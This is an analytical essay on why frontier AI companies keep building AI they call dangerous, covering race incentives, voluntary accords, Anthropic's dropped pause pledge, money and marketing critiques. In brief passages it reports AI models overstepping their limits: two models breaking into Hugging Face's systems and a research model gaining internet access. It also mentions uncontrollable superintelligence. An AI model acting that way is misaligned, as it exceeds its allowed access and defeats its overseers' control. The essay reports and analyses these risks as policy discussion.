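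Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which advocated slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who head rival companies, soon voiced support. None of these statements obliged any of the four to slow down, and both a sincere builder caught in a race and an insincere one would be expected to make them.

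OpenAI's conduct is more informative because it took several steps without waiting for its rivals. After two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it deactivated the unreleased one and restricted researchers' access to it. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it described that pause in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

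With these decisions, OpenAI gave up some weeks of research and a product launch while its competitors were free to carry on. This contradicts the view that competition makes it impossible for companies to stop. It also supports part of the objection's premise, since builders who noticed a specific danger did stop. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can accept losing a few weeks over a fault it expects to fix. Stopping for years over a danger nobody knows how to remove would mean giving up its place at the frontier, and no leading company did that in 2026.

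### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits, with internal monitoring, independent auditors and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though it might look like the agreement the companies had said they were waiting for. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and mentions that federal legislation could follow.

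The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up. His model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 4%.

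Gan also tests a rule that doesn't limit speed but makes every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%. The risk then falls only to 54%, so within the model, safety promises are a poor substitute for an agreement on speed. If just one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate how incentives work rather than forecast what will happen.

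### Who would gain from an agreed slowdown

Some critics see a commercial motive in the calls for coordination. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, among others, as warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not want to slow AI down, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while talking about the need to slow down. He argued in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced that if the leading lab meant it, it would stop using that model to advance the frontier and let everyone else have access to it.

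The criticism makes the calls for pacing weaker evidence of what the companies believe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs nothing and no new firms can enter, so the two firms would slow down only if they feared disaster. Real companies spend heavily on each new model and worry about newcomers. An agreement to slow down could save them money and preserve their lead even if AI were perfectly safe.

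Whether a coordinated slowdown would preserve the leading labs' advantage depends on its terms. When the firms in that model coordinate their pace, the leader waits at the safety threshold while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, so the leader loses its advantage. Howard's proposal would work similarly. Gan finds that labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, open releases come later, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals.

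## The reasons builders give, the money involved and the critics

Most builders who call AI dangerous argue that the technology is coming whatever they do, so careful people should be among those who make it. Sam Altman was making this argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a selection of court exhibits by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails. In another email that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

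### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it also had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." But it promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

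Altman (2026) left that promise out of *Our principles*. He wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

OpenAI's 2018 promise would have been awkward to keep. Amodei predicts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of progress at the current rate will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If OpenAI agreed with him and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, then by the terms of that promise it should now be helping Anthropic.

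### Musk and Hinton

Some builders say that AI is coming anyway but don't claim that their work makes it safer. Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised it was happening with or without him. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, and he preferred to participate. He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote these remarks in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

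Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected governments to misuse it. According to The New Yorker, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Curiosity can evidently keep someone working on a technology he fears, but it doesn't justify the work.

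### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the most developed defence. The company argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need large models to prove it. Renting access to another company's models would not be enough, because safety researchers need to retrain models and study their internal workings.

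Anthropic acknowledged that research of this kind could bring dangerous technology sooner. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay was a sacrifice, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and became widely known.

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The document calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also says that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic therefore defends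 its strategy only as the best choice under current conditions.

In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson (2026) objects that Anthropic clings to its safety mission while building ever more powerful agents. The company would reply that its mission requires building them. That reply works only if the technology would come anyway, the careful lab lowers the risk by more than its entry raises it, and the lab behaves differently from its rivals when safety costs money.

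### When entering the race lowers the risk

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careless lab leads and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful lab stays out, a careless one is sure to lead, so the risk is 30%. If the careful lab enters and has an even chance of leading, the risk averages 22.5%, plus whatever the extra competition adds. Entering therefore reduces the risk only if the competition adds less than 7.5 percentage points.

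These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the argument is to its assumptions.

| Change to the example | Entry helps if competition adds less than |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points |
| The rival is less careless than feared, with a risk of 20% | 2.5 points |
| Commercial pressure makes the careful lab less careful, with a risk of 25% | 2.5 points |
| Without the careful lab, there is a 10% chance that nobody builds the technology | 4.5 points |
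| The careful lab's example lowers the rival's risk to 27% | 9 points |

Coxon's complaint about "excessive paranoia" towards OpenAI and China matters because a lab that exaggerates how careless its rivals are will overestimate how much good it does by competing with them. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a model in 2026 also suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in caution than Anthropic's argument requires.

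There is also evidence in Anthropic's favor. It hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its precautions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's. It is much harder to tell how much Anthropic's models have pushed those companies to move faster.

The argument also gives others a reason to start their own labs. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build a safer alternative to it. Each founder may have been sincere, but every new lab, however careful, adds a competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the danger rises with the number of teams.

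### The appeal to China

When asked why they don't all stop together, builders often answer that China would carry on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped. In a later essay on policy, he compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also worries that AI could make autocratic repression permanent.

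Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that builders came up with this reason later, because it wasn't the one they gave when OpenAI began. The founders' emails support this. Altman's email named Google and didn't mention China. In September 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote, also without mentioning China, that they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They also worried that Musk himself might become the dictator.

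A reason adopted late can still be a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better point, that anyone who feared both losing to China and racing it would at least propose a treaty. That criticism of the companies was fair in mid-2025, but it is less fair to Anthropic now, because in June 2026 the company called for a pause that labs in several countries could verify.

Even if China would carry on, American companies would not necessarily have to go as fast as they can. Amodei credits export controls on advanced chips with much of America's lead. If he is right, the United States can stay ahead partly by holding China back, and could use some of that lead time to work on safety. A lead protects people only from what a rival government might do with AI, and it would make little difference which country built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

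### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pause development if the safeguards were not ready when a model was about to reach the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

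Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no single company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

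Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but now presents more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promises regular public reports on its models' risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic also gives up a powerful signal, because a company that stopped work would convince people of the danger in a way that a published report cannot.

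But Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciates the honesty, but concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

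The pledge always conflicted with the argument for being at the frontier, because a company that believes the world is safer while it leads has a reason to drop any promise that would make it lose the lead. Dropping the pledge is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic stopped believing in the danger, and stronger evidence that there is a limit to what it will sacrifice for safety, which is the case in the table where the careful lab becomes less careful.

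Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done some of this. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and the government to be able to block models that fail.

### The money

Builders stand to make a great deal of money. Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $800 billion in April. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, an employee who owned one ten-thousandth of the company would have about $97 million in shares. Yudkowsky and Soares say OpenAI researchers earn six- to seven-figure salaries.

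Money was part of OpenAI's plan from the start. In his first email to Musk, Altman proposed that a nonprofit should hold the technology for the world while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works". Two years later, during negotiations over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. They called this attitude wrong and compared it to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. Their admission shows how money can affect people who also seem to care about the danger.

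OpenAI once capped shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to pursue unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic, as it explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. By that reasoning, OpenAI restored the incentive when it abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. A nonprofit board still controls the company, but Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the board's new members were putting more pressure on OpenAI to deliver returns to investors.

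Anthropic's position is harder to judge. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to the company's mission, because it pays for frontier research and gives Anthropic influence over policy and the rest of the industry. That is plausible, but it means almost anything profitable also serves the mission. An outsider can tell whether Anthropic is acting for profit or for the mission only when the two conflict. They did when Anthropic held back the first Claude, and they would have again if it had ever had to pause.

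### Explanations other than greed

Yudkowsky and Soares think people overrate incentives as an explanation. They believe builders have become used to risks that would horrify other engineers, and are over-optimistic in the way founders usually are. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of running into obstacles at 20%. They say people offer a number like that when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone.

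Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many builders accept the arguments without feeling their emotional weight. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in that remark, and doubt that anyone really picturing their friends' deaths would make it. In their account, OpenAI's founders were not among the people who thought in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence might be really difficult.

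Much of this is guesswork, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They had also advised Altman, Musk and Amodei against their plans, so they are hardly neutral. Their historical examples show that inventors can be blind to danger, but not how often. Thomas Midgley, for instance, poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, builders can carry on calmly because they underestimate the danger, so their calm should not reassure anyone.

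Newport blames ideology for the companies' focus on their most hazardous agents. He thinks their leaders hope such agents will bring about a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. He does not accept that the market forces them to do this work, since he believes they could drop it and lose almost nothing. He may underestimate the demand for agents. Anthropic advertises its Claude Opus 5 model for "long-running agents", so customers evidently want AI that works by itself for long stretches. But they have much less need for agents with hacking tools and no safety checks, which worry him most.

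### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the warnings are part of the sales pitch. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists several ways builders can gain by frightening people. Investors may reason that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightened governments may pass regulations that burden competitors, including those who release their models openly. A company can also present its own product as the safe one. Ng, a strong supporter of open source, adds that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about substance.

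In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says he thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that talk of extinction feeds the myth. He also thinks these men now seem to believe it, which is a reason to question their authority but not their sincerity.

The companies did not invent the warnings. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* (If Anyone Builds It) that they were also warning about the danger years before the companies existed. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

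Altman's early statements, even the private ones, are less conclusive than they look, because he was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in those years a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars from worried donors by calling AI a threat to the world.

Alarm has drawbacks as a way of selling AI to the public. After Coxon's resignation, Marcus called for a boycott of both companies' consumer products, and Newport suggested that Congress should act next. Heads of bigger technology companies have tended to play down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos called them overhyped in 2018. Altman has also played down the danger. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he did not mention the threat to humanity's existence when he addressed Congress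 in 2023, and instead listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation. Amodei writes that it has become popular in the industry to say that AI needs "better marketing". He rejects this idea because he thinks people are right to see real risks.

Even if warnings put off customers, they could still help a company with investors or regulators. Amodei's testing proposal would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would spare small competitors and so answers part of Ng's complaint. But large developers of open models would still face costs that Anthropic can easily afford. Marketing may therefore explain why a particular executive issues a particular warning, but it is a poor explanation for why so many people with nothing to sell have said the same thing.

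### What a selfish motive does to an argument

A company that profits from being at the frontier would probably say that its presence there makes the world safer, whether or not this was true. Suppose there is a 95% chance that it would say so if the claim were true and a 90% chance if it were false. Someone who started at even odds should then move only to 51% after hearing the company say it. If an observer with nothing to gain would say the same thing 60% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it from them should move that person from even odds to 75%. The company's statement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true.

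The argument behind the claim can hold up without relying on the company's word. Outsiders can examine whether safety methods that work on small models fail on large ones, or whether rivals copied Anthropic's policies, and the entry calculation gives the same answer whoever does it. The builders' motive most undermines the estimates that outsiders can't easily check, such as how careful a lab will be under pressure and how reckless its rivals are. Builders have an incentive to overestimate both, because both errors favour carrying on. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence deserves more weight than the company's confidence in its own care, because the admission makes carrying on harder to defend.
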